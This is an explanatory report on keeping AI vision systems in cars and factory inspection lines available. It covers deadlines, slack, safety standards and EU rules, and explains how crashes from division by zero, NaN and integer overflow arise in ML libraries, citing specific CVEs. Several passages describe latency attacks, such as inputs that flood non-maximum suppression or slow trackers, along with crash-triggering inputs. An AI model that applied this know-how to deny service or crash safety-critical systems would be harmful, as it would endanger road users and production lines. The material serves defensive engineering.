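# Availability of AI in vehicles and industrial inspection: crashes, exhausted resources and denial of service

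## How an AI system becomes unavailable

Availability is the degree to which a system delivers a usable result when it is needed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines it as "readiness for correct service". When most software is unavailable, the user has to wait. But a vehicle keeps moving while its software computes how to steer, and a production line keeps carrying parts while software inspects them, so a late result can be as useless as no result. AI makes it harder to deliver results on time because a trained model needs a lot of computation and the processing around it can depend on what the camera shows.

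### Two running examples

The vehicle in this report has a camera that takes perhaps 30 images, or frames, a second. An object detector, which is a neural network trained on labelled pictures, turns each frame into a list of boxes, each with a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. Detectors tend to put several overlapping boxes around the same pedestrian, so a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the best box and deletes the duplicates. NMS needs more computation when more boxes enter it. Some newer detectors, such as YOLOv10, don't use NMS, but Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that the computational load can then move to the next stage, the tracker, which matches boxes with those from earlier frames to give each object a history and a speed. A planner computes a path from these tracks, and the brakes and steering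 carry it out.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) uses a simplified version of this on small test cars. One network turns the road image into a steering target, and the motors follow it. The network must finish within 33 ms, about the time until the next frame, and the whole process from image to motor must finish within 100 ms. The test cars drove at 1–2 m/s, so they covered 10 to 20 cm in 100 ms. A car on a motorway at 108 km/h covers 3 m in the same time.

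On the inspection line, a sensor detects a part and triggers a camera, and a model classifies the image. Based on the result, a programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that runs the machinery, operates a reject gate, such as a flap, a push rod or an air jet. The model can run on different devices. *Automated Defect Detection for Mass-Produced Electronic Components* (2025) describes a system in which an ordinary PC receives the images over Ethernet while PLCs drive the push rods and valves. In this arrangement, the machinery can keep moving after the PC fails.

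In *Integration of Machine Vision and PLC-Based Control for Scalable Quality Inspection*, Maślanka, Jancarczyk and Rysinski (2025) used a camera with the model on board. Their PLC takes a majority vote over three consecutive inspections, which cut the rate of false alarms from 7.5% to 5.4% but delays the final verdict until all three are complete. Average response times were 55 to 59 ms on a laboratory station. A line running at the 700 to 950 parts a minute they report would have a new part every 63 to 86 ms.

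### Deadlines, slack and the slow tail

A deadline is the latest moment at which a result is still useful to whatever acts on it. On a conveyor belt, it depends mostly on the belt's speed and the distance between the camera and the device that acts on the result. *Employing Hybrid Image Processing for Grape Sorting* (Wezstein, Stelzl and Heizmann, 2026) describes a machine that photographs grapes on a belt moving at 3 m/s and blows the bad ones out with air jets about 60 mm further on. A grape covers that distance in 20 ms. Tests on the prototype showed that only 13.5 ms of this was available for everything up to the decision about the grape. The other 6.5 ms probably goes on communication, valves, tubing and the flight of the air. Some lines allow far more time, such as the pharmaceutical filling line in *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial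 line* (Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues, 2026), which allows 500 ms per acquisition.

Slack is the time between the end of a computation and its deadline. In the laboratory, the grape sorter took 10.7 ms on average to produce a result, which left 2.8 ms of slack. The slowest of about four million measurements took 14.0 ms, so its slack was −0.5 ms and the result came too late for the jet. Engineers call such an output a stale result because it describes a part or a scene that has already moved on.

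Averages hide these cases, which is why people who run such systems quote a high percentile. The 99th-percentile latency is the response time that 99 of 100 requests stay within. On a fast machine even this is coarse. The grape sorter's 99.9th percentile was 13.2 ms, safely inside the deadline, but the test ran at about 1,550 grapes a second, and a statistic that ignores one grape in a thousand ignores about three every two seconds. (A counter on the prototype machine, which had faster hardware, recorded no misses at all.)

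Slack also determines how far one stage can slow down before anything goes wrong. Gu and colleagues work this out for stages that run one after another. Let *T* be the normal time for the whole pipeline, *D* the deadline, and *f* the share of *T* that one stage normally takes. If that stage becomes *A* times slower and nothing else changes, the pipeline takes *T* × (1 + *f*(*A* − 1)), and it misses the deadline only if

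*A* > 1 + (*D*/*T* − 1)/*f*

Suppose a car's pipeline must finish within 100 ms and normally takes 60 ms, including 6 ms for non-maximum suppression (NMS). NMS would have to take nearly eight times as long before the braking command was late. If the pipeline normally takes 95 ms, with the same 6 ms for NMS, the command is late even if the NMS time less than doubles. This calculation is a first approximation, and queues or shared hardware can make the delay longer.

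### Wrong answers and missing answers

An availability failure occurs when an AI system gives no answer or gives one late. It differs from an integrity failure, in which the system gives a wrong answer, such as when a detector labels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign or a model passes a cracked part. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes the same distinction for attacks on machine learning, and describes an availability breakdown as interference with "timely and reliable access" to a system's services.

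Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish silence, in which the system produces no output, from the wider class of halts, in which the output stops changing. Downstream software can detect silence from the missing output alone, but a frozen output looks like a stream of valid detections of a motionless scene.

An accuracy monitor can miss all of these failures because it checks only the answers the model returns. On a line that inspects 1,000 parts, for example, the model might return 950 verdicts, of which 931 are correct. The monitor would show 98% accuracy because it leaves out the 50 parts that passed without a verdict. Unless it also checks the time, it counts a correct verdict as a success even if the verdict arrives after the part has passed the gate.

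Nguyen and colleagues found the same thing on physical test cars. When they delayed or dropped camera frames, the frame rate fell by about 75%, while the steering values moved by less than 0.1 from normal. At a nominal 30 frames a second, that drop leaves about 133 ms between frames, which is longer than the car's entire 100 ms budget from image to motor. When they instead overwrote the steering commands after the network had produced them, the steering deviated by 0.72 and the frame rate stayed within 0.3% of normal. A check on the steering alone would catch the overwritten commands but probably miss the delayed or dropped frames. The cars were slow and ran on a marked track, with ten short runs per attack. At road speed, old frames would presumably disturb the steering sooner.

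One of their attacks altered each image in repeated small steps until the network gave a wrong steering target. It also raised processing time by 3,360% and cut the frame rate by 68.5%. Most of the added load came from the set-up, which ran the alterations on the car's own processor. Still, an investigation of the steering errors alone would have missed the slowdown.

### Three routes to unavailability

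*The program crashes.* A planner might estimate the time to a collision by dividing the distance to the car ahead by the closing speed. When both cars drive at the same speed, the closing speed is zero. On many processors, integer division by zero raises an error that ends the program unless the code handles it. Months of testing may not trigger this error. Avižienis and colleagues would call the faulty line of code a dormant fault, which does nothing until some input activates it. It then produces an error inside the program, and the error becomes a failure once it reaches the output.

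*The program finishes late.* The system keeps running, and every answer may be correct. The grape sorter's 14.0 ms is an example. Of the average 10.7 ms, assembling the camera's lines into images and cutting out the grapes took 9.5 ms. Sending the data to the PC, running the neural network and returning the result took only 1.2 ms, so a faster model would have helped little. Wezstein and colleagues changed how the machine assembles the lines, which cut the slowest result to 11.3 ms.

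*Another user holds the resource.* Several applications or production lines may send their images to one model server. If one line sends 500 archived images for re-checking in a single batch, requests from the next line queue behind them, and that line's parts go past the gate without a verdict even though its own camera and PLC work normally. Waiting times rise steeply as a server approaches full load. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that raised demand on a shared server only 2.16-fold, but near capacity it increased other users' 99th-percentile latency by a factor of 2.26 to 12.8, depending on how the requests arrived.

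One kind of failure can cause another. When a stage runs late, work queues up in front of it, and an unlimited queue can fill the memory and crash the program.

### Accidents, attacks and floods

These failures can happen without an attacker. Crowds of pedestrians at a rush-hour junction slow non-maximum suppression (NMS) by giving it more boxes to compare, and so does a printed pattern that triggers hundreds of false boxes. The zero closing speed can arise in ordinary traffic or because a driver matches speeds on purpose. Avižienis and colleagues classify an attack as a malicious external fault, which can do harm only where the system already has a weakness. A check for zero before the division, or a limit on the number of boxes, therefore helps whether or not the fault is deliberate.

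Accidental overloads are easier to predict than deliberate ones. An engineer can use driving logs to estimate how often a crowded junction overloads the tracker. But an attacker who has found an input that overloads it can repeat that input at will, at the worst moment and against every car with the same software, and the logs provide no basis for estimating how often this will happen.

Exhausting a model's computation also differs from flooding a network, the better-known way to deny a service. A flood sends requests or oversized packets until the bandwidth or the connection tables run out, and operators respond with rate limits, filters and spare capacity. A latency attack is an input chosen to make a model or its pipeline do far more work than a normal input of the same size. It uses up processor time, memory bandwidth or energy, and a single image may be enough. If NMS has to compare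 every box with every other, for example, 100 boxes need 4,950 comparisons and 1,000 boxes need 499,500, while the image stays the same size. Gu and colleagues note that the closest older attacks are inputs crafted to make a hash table or a text-pattern search extremely slow. A rate limiter or a size filter lets a latency attack through, so protection has to be inside the pipeline, at the stage where the work multiplies. A factory that sends its images over a network to a shared server needs both kinds of defence.

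### Availability as a ratio, and the state after a failure

Reliability engineers express availability as a fraction of time. Adams (2017), in *Formulas*, a NASA reference sheet, gives the standard form:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

Availability depends on the mean time between failures (MTBF) and the mean time to repair (MTTR). An inspection computer that fails every 200 hours and takes two hours to repair has an availability of 99.0%. If an automatic restart brings it back in one minute, availability rises to 99.99%. With two-hour repairs, it would have to run 24,000 hours, nearly three years, between failures to reach the same figure, so faster recovery is often the cheaper way to raise availability.

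A system's availability figure depends heavily on what counts as repair time. *Availability* (Adams, 2016) distinguishes inherent availability, which assumes ideal support and counts only the repair itself, from operational availability, which also counts planned maintenance, waiting for parts and administrative delay. A supplier quoting inherent availability can therefore give a much higher figure than a plant manager measuring operational availability, even when both figures are correct.

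In systems with deadlines, the availability ratio can also count a program as working while all its results are late, and it doesn't show how the downtime is distributed. An availability of 99.99% allows 8.6 seconds of downtime a day. If that is spread over 86 gaps of a tenth of a second, it may be tolerable, because a tracker can often bridge a few missing frames. During a single 8.6-second outage, however, a vehicle at 108 km/h travels about 260 m. A useful requirement therefore includes a deadline, a maximum rate of missed deadlines and a maximum outage length, as well as the ratio.

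A system's requirements should also state what happens after it fails. A fail-safe system stops in a harmless state after a fault, while a fail-operational one keeps working for as long as safety needs it. An inspection line can usually be fail-safe, because it can stop the belt or send every part without a verdict to the reject bin. One grape sorter applies a preset choice, keep or reject, whenever the classifier is too slow, and the worst outcome is some wasted fruit or a few bad grapes in the wine. A car can stop harmlessly only in the right place. *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that more than 100 robotaxis halted in Wuhan, some in moving traffic, a few months after a power outage stopped Waymo cars in San Francisco. A car in the middle lane has to get out of traffic before it stops, so at least the sensing,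 computing and braking it needs to do that must be fail-operational.

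## Setting deadlines and deciding what happens when they are missed

A deadline should be based on the harm a missing result would cause. A limit based only on the computer's speed may be too loose in one situation and needlessly tight in another. The engineer lists the system's functions and works out what would happen if each one stopped producing results or produced them late. The engineer then estimates how much time there is before harm occurs, divides that time among the stages of the pipeline, and decides what the system should do if a result still doesn't arrive in time.

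### What happens if a function goes silent

Safety engineers call the first part of this work a hazard analysis. In one common method, the hazard and operability study, a team applies guide words such as "none", "late" and "too much" to each function. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, used this and two other methods to analyse automated lane centring, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane. For that one function, it derived five safety goals for the vehicle and 73 safety requirements.

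For the car and the inspection line, part of the list might look like this:

| Function | If it is silent or late | Time before harm | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting pedestrians | The car doesn't brake | Under a second | Brake using a second, simpler sensor |
| Tracking other cars | The planner uses old positions | A few frames | Extrapolate briefly, then slow down |
| Showing the scene to passengers | The screen goes blank | No harm | Restart |
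| Judging a part | The part reaches the gate without a verdict | Travel time from camera to gate | Reject the part |
| Archiving images | Records are missing | Hours, until the local disk is full | Store locally and catch up |
| Stopping a robot when a person comes near | The robot keeps moving | A fraction of a second | Stop the robot |

### Finding the time before harm

A car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) covers 15 m while it waits for a result that is one second late. Whether that is too far depends on the room ahead. Let *d* be the distance at which a pedestrian comes into view, *v* the car's speed and *a* its deceleration under braking. The car covers *v* × *t* before it starts to brake and *v*²/(2*a*) while braking, so it stops in time only if

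*t* < *d*/*v* − *v*/(2*a*)

If a pedestrian comes into view 30 m ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s, and the car brakes at 6 m/s², it has 0.75 s to start braking. If it starts one second after that limit, it has 3.75 m left and hits the pedestrian at about 48 km/h. At 10 m/s, it would have 2.2 s to start braking, so slowing down is a useful reaction when the computer is responding slowly.

*COLA* (Liu, Wang and Zhao, 2023) estimated such limits by delaying the control command a little more each time until the car crashed. A car following another at 35 km/h with a 10 m gap could tolerate a delay of 411 ms, and at 20 km/h it could tolerate 622 ms. When something emerged from behind an obstruction 3.9 m ahead of a car doing 25 km/h, the limit fell to 160 ms. Baidu's Apollo driving software averaged 74 ms in the tests, which met all of these limits, but its slowest result, 203 ms, missed the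 tightest one. Newer hardware is probably faster, but an engineer still has to design for the tightest limit the car may face, or make the car slow down when the computer can't respond in time.

At 600 parts a minute, a new part reaches the inspection camera every 100 ms, so the model has to finish ten parts a second on average to prevent a queue. The deadline for each verdict can be longer than 100 ms, however. If the belt moves at 0.5 m/s and the gate is 50 cm beyond the camera, a part takes one second to reach the gate. If the gate needs 50 ms to move, the verdict is due within 950 ms. About ten parts are between the camera and the gate at any time, and the software must match each verdict to the right one. If the matching is off by one part, the gate rejects a good part and passes the defective one.

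Harm on the inspection line can mostly be estimated by counting the parts that pass uninspected. A 20-second restart lets 200 parts through. If 1% of parts are defective, about two of those 200 will be. How much that matters depends on the product and on whether a later check would catch them.

### Dividing the time among the stages

Liu and colleagues split a car's reaction time into three parts: the wait for the next sensor frame, the computing time of each module, and the time data spends waiting between modules. Developers often start measuring only when the frame arrives, which leaves out the first part.

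Data can spend longer waiting than being processed. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) describes a typical configuration of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in which one timer starts part of the perception work every 100 ms and another starts the control step every 30 ms. Data that just misses both timers can wait up to 130 ms. *A Real-Time Bike-Pedestrian Safety System with Wide-Angle Perception and Evaluation Testbed* (2026) describes a system that warns pedestrians at junctions. Detection, tracking and the decision took 30 ms, while a USB camera normally added 50 to 100 ms. A distracted pedestrian needs 1.87 s of warning. With a camera delay of 200 ms, the average warning came 0.57 s earlier than needed. At 500 ms, the average margin was only 0.08 s, so some warnings presumably came too late.

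Suppose the car in the braking example uses similar components. Its 750 ms might divide like this:

| Stage | Longest time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next frame | 33 ms | Configured |
| Camera readout and transfer | 100 ms | Measured |
| Wait for the perception timer | 100 ms | Configured |
| Detection, tracking and planning | 200 ms | Measured |
| Wait for the control timer | 30 ms | Configured |
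| Build-up of brake pressure | 200 ms | Specified |
| **Total** | **663 ms** | |

This leaves 87 ms of slack, but only if the software acts on the first detection. Many trackers require several detections before confirming an object. If this one requires three, the two extra perception cycles add 200 ms, and the car brakes 113 ms too late.

The last column follows *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), which labels each term of a safety stop as specified on a data sheet, configured by the engineer or measured. The label matters because one stage can have two very different figures. The wireless link in that system normally took 30 to 39 ms, but its watchdog, a timer that acts when messages stop, could wait up to 192 ms. A budget based on the measured 39 ms would therefore be too short when messages stop.

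A pipeline can meet every stage's deadline and still combine data from different moments. If the software merges a camera image with a lidar scan taken 80 ms later, an oncoming car closing at 30 m/s appears in two places 2.4 m apart. Yano and Azumi therefore argue for limiting the age of data and the time gap between sensors, as well as the total delay.

They also doubt that anyone can guarantee the total. Computing time on these processors varies with the scene, the state of the hardware and whatever else is running, so a proven upper bound is usually too high to be useful, while the slowest measured time plus a margin may be too low. They expect rare misses and think the program that handles them must be guaranteed processor time when everything else is failing.

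### The fault tolerant time interval

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, defines the fault tolerant time interval as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event, according to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024). The vehicle must detect the fault and react to it within that interval.

If the car's detector crashes just as the pedestrian comes into view, braking still has to take full effect within 750 ms. Building brake pressure takes 200 ms, which leaves 550 ms to notice the crash and send a command by another route. *A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles* (2023) reports a monitor that checked a video stream every 100 ms, but moving the work to new software containers took up to 1,710 ms. At 15 m/s, a car travels about 27 m in the combined 1,810 ms. A restart is therefore far too slow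 for this fault, and the backup has to be running already.

Engineers usually give each safety goal a fault tolerant time interval, the time between a fault and the hazardous event it could cause. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) does this for a highway driving function with a main and a backup channel, where the switching logic must pick the right channel before the interval ends. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* notes that engineers can record the time of a fault exactly but must judge subjectively when the hazardous event starts. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) adds that ISO 26262 calls for dividing the interval but gives very little guidance on how. A reviewer should therefore ask for the speed, distance and braking assumptions behind each interval.

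### Why a percentage is not enough

The same delay can have different consequences depending on how the system responds. Gu and colleagues describe SlowTrack, a latency attack on a car's tracker that caused crashes in about 95% of simulated runs. They point out that if the car's fallback were a safe stop, a similar delay would end the trip instead of causing a crash. An availability percentage doesn't show this difference or how long each outage lasted.

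Over 8,000 production hours, roughly a year of continuous running, 99.9% availability allows 8 hours of downtime. A single 8-hour stop loses a shift's output, but staff notice it quickly. The same downtime could also be spread over 1,440 restarts of 20 seconds, about one every five and a half hours, which staff may never notice. If the belt keeps moving at ten parts per second and the gate lets parts through by default, 288,000 parts pass uninspected during those restarts. At a defect rate of 1%, about 2,880 of them are defective.

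Raising availability to 99.99% would still let 28,800 uninspected parts through. If the gate instead rejects every part without a verdict, none get through, even at 99.9% availability, but someone then has to reinspect or scrap 288,000 rejected parts, nearly all of them good.

A requirement for this line could set four limits. At least 9,999 of every 10,000 verdicts must arrive within 950 ms. The gate must reject any part without a verdict. The belt must stop after ten missing verdicts in a row. Inspection must resume within one minute of such a stop, and these stops may happen no more than once a week. The figures are examples, but a test can check each of them, and each limits a particular kind of harm.

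### What the safety standards require

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety-related electronics, and other industries derive their own standards from it. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), IEC 61508 is written for a machine, such as an industrial plant, with a control system and often a separate protection system. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level, expressed as a probability of dangerous failure. A camera that stops a robot ten times a shift for no reason can therefore still meet its level, so the factory has to specify availability separately.

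Such a separation is often impossible in a car, because its safety depends on the control systems themselves. ISO 26262 therefore starts from hazards. The developer rates each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how well people can control the outcome. This rating determines an automotive safety integrity level, from A to D (the strictest), which the developer assigns to a safety goal. In ISO's example, an airbag must deploy only in a crash that calls for it. Shutting the airbag off would satisfy that goal, because the goal only rules out wrong deployment. Automated braking also needs goals that rule out failing to brake when necessary.

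Part 10 of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, has a chapter on safety-related availability. It covers the driving states in which losing a function is itself dangerous, the prevention of hazardous events after a fault, and operation after the vehicle's first reaction to the fault. This last phase has its own time limit, the emergency operation tolerant time interval, which is how long the vehicle may continue on its backup without unreasonable risk. A car might have under a second to switch to its backup computer and then a few minutes to leave the road. Part 10 is guidance, and the binding requirements are in the other parts. A third edition of the standard is due, and its software part is already in draft. UL's *What to Expect With Version 3 of ISO 26262* explains that vehicles that keep driving after a fault need high integrity as well as high availability, typically through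 independent hardware.

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a memory leak that halts the detector, but not nominal performance, which makes a slow AI system hard to classify. A detector that slows down because a junction is crowded has not malfunctioned. That case belongs mainly to ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, which deals with hazards from a function that works as built but isn't good enough for the situation. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both approaches to AI components in road vehicles. A team that assigns late results to only ISO 26262 or ISO 21448 may overlook the causes covered by the other.

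UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe. The Federal Register's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists the standard under "process measures", along with functional safety and the safety of the intended functionality. The label fits because these standards govern how a developer sets and justifies a deadline, but none of them specifies how many milliseconds an object detector may take.

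### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Developers can achieve this through redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans". The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms for safely interrupting operation. The article sets no deadline or availability figure. Its list of AI-specific attacks includes inputs that cause a model to make a mistake. A latency attack can leave every answer correct, so it fits better under the broader duty to resist attempts to alter a system's "use, outputs or performance".

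The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the dates in July 2026. The high-risk requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I.

Even then, Article 15 won't apply directly to most cars. Vehicles that need EU type approval, the official check of a model before sale, fall under Section B of Annex I, to which only a few articles of the Act apply. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act also amends four vehicle regulations, which cover cars, motorcycles and tractors, among others. These amendments require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Any such duty on carmakers will therefore come from type-approval law.

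The 2026 regulation moved machinery to Section B as well. The Commission must now add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. Many inspection systems will not be covered by these either, because AI used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A camera that checks shampoo labels is clearly outside the rules, and one that stops a press when a hand enters is clearly a safety component. A camera that looks for cracks in brake discs is harder to classify, because it does quality control but a dangerous part could end up on the road if it reports nothing.

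### Whether stopping counts as safe

A stopped conveyor is usually safe, unless parts are sitting in an oven or glue is setting. Engineers and lawyers disagree about whether a stopped car is safe. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) argues for stopping because a car can usually reach a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state that ends its trip, in much less time than the trip would take. A relatively simple safety system can therefore keep people safe by ending the trip, whereas an aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches a runway.

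In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith objects to counting every stop as a minimal risk condition. He wrote it after Waymo's cars stopped in junctions and traffic lanes during the power outage in San Francisco. Smith wants SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, to set a minimum standard for the condition. If a car pauses in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't, he says, it arguably belongs at level 3, which relies on a person to take over, rather than level 4, which doesn't. He quotes Waymo's explanation that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but a spike in their requests for confirmation created a backlog.

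Part of the disagreement is about what has to be safe. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that ISO 26262, the draft of ISO 21448 and SAE J3016 all lacked definitions of "fail-safe" and "fail-operational". Most of the definitions they collected treat a safe state as a condition of the system under study, which may be a single component, but others mean that the vehicle and its occupants are safe. A detector that switches itself off after a fault has reached a safe state by the first definition, even if this leaves the car unable to sense its surroundings at 108 km/h. "Fail-operational" is also used in two ways. *System Reliability Engineering in the Age of Industry 4.0* (2024) uses it for systems that keep their full functionality after a fault, while others use it for systems that keep only enough to reach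 a stop. If a contract requires a "fail-operational" system without defining the term, the buyer could get either kind.

Whether a stop is safe depends largely on the traffic behind. A driver who approaches at 30 m/s, takes 1.5 s to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 m to stop, so a car stopped in the lane 80 m beyond a blind bend is in serious danger. On a street where traffic moves at 15 m/s, the same driver needs about 41 m, and the same stop may be acceptable for a short time. It becomes less acceptable if the car blocks an ambulance, is on a railway crossing or waits an hour for recovery, or if dozens of other cars stop at the same moment.

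Whether a car should stop in its lane also depends on what else it can still do. A car that has lost all its sensors should probably brake in its lane, because driving on blind is worse. A car that has lost only one camera can usually drive slowly to the roadside. The safety requirement should therefore state where the car may stop, how long it may stay there and which functions must keep working to get it there. If stopping in the lane is unacceptable on a given road, the backup must be able to run long enough to drive the car to the next safe place.

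## Finding arithmetic errors that crash the program

A car whose detector has just crashed may have about half a second to react, but a restart can take seconds. Developers therefore try to find faults that can crash the program before they release it. Arithmetic errors are a good place to start because a single unusual number can trigger them.

### What happens when a program divides by zero

The planner in the first section estimates the time to a collision by dividing the gap to the car ahead by the closing speed. Suppose it stores the speed as a whole number of centimetres per second, so any closing speed below 1 cm/s becomes zero. Steadily following another car on a motorway is then enough to make the planner divide by zero, even if the two cars' speeds don't match exactly.

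An x86 processor, the type in most PCs, can't complete a whole-number division by zero, so it interrupts the program and passes control to the operating system. Linux then sends the program a signal named SIGFPE, short for "floating-point exception", although no floating-point number is involved. By default the signal ends the process, including every other module running inside it. A program can install a handler for the signal, but this seldom helps, because the processor usually returns to the same division and fails again. C++ exception handling doesn't catch the signal, and a Python application also crashes if the division is in a compiled library it calls. The program has to check the divisor before it divides.

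Checking for a zero divisor isn't enough. Dividing the most negative 32-bit integer by −1 raises the same signal on x86, because the result is one too large to store. 64-bit ARM processors, which are common in onboard computers and smart cameras, return zero when an integer is divided by zero, and the program keeps running. On such a chip the planner would calculate a time to collision of zero seconds and might brake hard on an open road. A team that develops on PCs and deploys on ARM can therefore spend days on a crash that wouldn't happen in the car, while missing the false braking.

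ONNX Runtime's *Fix integer division by zero crash in CPU EP Div operator* shows that widely used software still contained this error in 2026. ONNX Runtime runs trained models on many kinds of devices. Its division operator didn't check integer divisors for zero, so dividing an array of 8-bit integers by zero crashed the process. The corrected operator returns an error instead. If the divisor is a constant stored in the model, it is checked once, when the model loads. Otherwise, the operator checks the divisors before each division.

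After an error message, the application has no result for that frame, but it can discard the frame and continue with the next one 33 ms later, whereas a crash forces a restart.

### Infinities and values that are not numbers

Floating-point numbers, which computers use for fractions and very large values, usually follow the IEEE 754 standard, under which dividing by zero does not stop the program. Dividing a positive number by zero gives infinity, and dividing zero by zero gives a special value called "not a number" (NaN). Infinity is the right answer for the planner, since two cars at the same speed never collide. But if a new track starts with both its gap and its closing speed set to zero, the result is NaN.

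Every greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. If the time to collision is NaN, a planner that brakes when the time is below two seconds will not brake, but one that brakes unless the time is at least two seconds will. The two rules behave identically for ordinary numbers, and a reviewer could easily approve either.

NaN also spreads, because almost any calculation that includes it gives NaN. Suppose a tracker updates each object's speed by adding 90% of the old estimate to 10% of the new measurement. After a single NaN measurement, the estimate stays NaN until something resets the track, as a restart after a crash would. The program keeps producing output on time, so a watchdog detects no fault, but the planner gets no usable speed.

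Low-precision arithmetic makes infinities more likely. Many deployed models use 16-bit floating-point numbers to save time and memory, and the largest such number is 65,504. In the PyTorch forum thread *AdaptiveAvgPool2d causes some data to contain Inf*, a user found infinities after a network averaged a 256 × 256 map down to 2 × 2. The sum probably overflowed before it was divided. Each output averages 16,384 values, so their sum exceeds 65,504 once the average is above about 4, even though the average itself would fit. The suggested workaround was to run this step in 32 bits.

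An empty scene can also produce NaN. Attention layers, which many newer perception models contain, turn a row of scores into weights by subtracting the largest score from each and taking exponentials. Software excludes an item by setting its score to minus infinity. If it excludes every item, the subtraction becomes minus infinity minus minus infinity, which is NaN. PyTorch's *Add a private _safe_softmax* turns such a row into zeros. Its developers also discussed a slower version that would be less likely to turn genuine errors elsewhere into zeros.

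A NaN can still cause a crash later, when code converts it to a whole number. GopalakrishnanN (2026), in *GridSample*, fixed a weakness in the CPU version of ONNX Runtime's GridSample operator, which picks pixels out of an image at positions the network has calculated. NaN, infinite or huge positions could become invalid array positions and make the program read outside the image's memory. The fix moves such positions to the image border or treats them as outside the image. A reviewer noted that the version for Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs) had the same weakness and could crash the GPU's working state, but the developers left that for later. Since a car usually runs its detector on a GPU, the team has to check which version of the operator was fixed.

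### Sizes that wrap around

A signed 32-bit integer, the usual type for whole numbers in C++ programs, can hold values up to 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. If a calculation goes one higher, the result usually wraps around to −2,147,483,648. This integer overflow does the most harm when the number is a size, because the program uses it to reserve memory.

OSV's *CVE-2023-25667* (2023) describes such a flaw in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, which crashed when it opened certain animated GIF files. The size of the decoded file is the product of its width, height, colour channels and frames. For a Full HD screen recording with 346 frames, that is

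1920 × 1080 × 3 × 346 = 2,152,396,800

The product, 2,152,396,800, is just above 2³¹ (2,147,483,648), so it wraps around to −2,142,570,496 in a signed 32-bit integer. The product for 345 frames would still fit. If the program then converts the negative number to the unsigned 64-bit size that memory functions expect, the result is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ bytes, far more memory than any computer has. The request fails, and the program ends unless it handles the failure. If the program continues with a wrong size, it accesses memory outside its own and the operating system stops it with a segmentation fault, as happened in TensorFlow.

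A larger file can be more dangerous. In a program with the same arithmetic and no other check, the size of 691 frames would exceed 2³² bytes and wrap around to a small positive number. The program would reserve only 3.6 MB and then try to write 4.3 GB into it.

The arithmetic applies to any large batch of images, not just to animated GIFs, which neither the car nor the inspection line needs to open. In the first section, one production line sent 500 archived pictures for re-checking. At Full HD, those pictures would contain 3.1 billion values.

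CIRCL's *CVE-2021-37669* (2021) describes a crash in TensorFlow's operator for non-maximum suppression (NMS). The operator takes the maximum number of boxes to keep as an argument, stores it as a signed integer and uses it to set the size of a list. The list's size must be an unsigned 64-bit integer, so an argument of −1 is converted to 18,446,744,073,709,551,615, and the program crashes when it tries to make a list that long. The record's summary describes a division by zero, but its title and explanation describe the faulty conversion. Rejecting negative limits before using them prevents the crash.

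Some programs also stop on purpose. TensorFlow tests assumptions with a statement called CHECK, which ends the process if the assumption is false. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Tensorflow package* lists a flaw in which the element count overflowed while TensorFlow was reshaping an array, and a CHECK then failed. Ending the process protects memory from corruption. That is sensible on a training server, but in a moving car a failed CHECK needs to return an error to code that can handle it.

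TensorFlow fixed these flaws by 2023, but similar ones keep appearing elsewhere. Aikido's *onnxruntime-c is vulnerable to Out-of-bound read* (2026) describes an operator that checked whether an index was too large but not whether it was negative, so an index of −10 reached outside the array. vuln.today's *CVE-2025-55552* mainly covers a flaw in PyTorch 2.8.0, which SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-55552* attributes to an integer overflow that can lead to denial of service. The vuln.today page also lists a July 2026 out-of-bounds memory read in another GIF decoder, this one in torchvision, PyTorch's image library.

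ONNX Runtime's developers have been removing arithmetic errors in groups. Version 1.24.3, from March 2026, fixed an integer truncation that caused out-of-bounds memory reads and writes, as well as a division by zero when batch sizes didn't match. Version 1.25.0 followed in April with fixes for overflows in several operators. *Use SafeInt for size arithmetic in CPU tensor operators to prevent overflow* replaces plain multiplication of sizes with a type that detects overflow. The products are 64-bit, so they overflow only above nine quintillion elements. No camera produces that many, so the change mainly protects against corrupt or malicious sizes.

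### Ariane 5 and the Boeing 787

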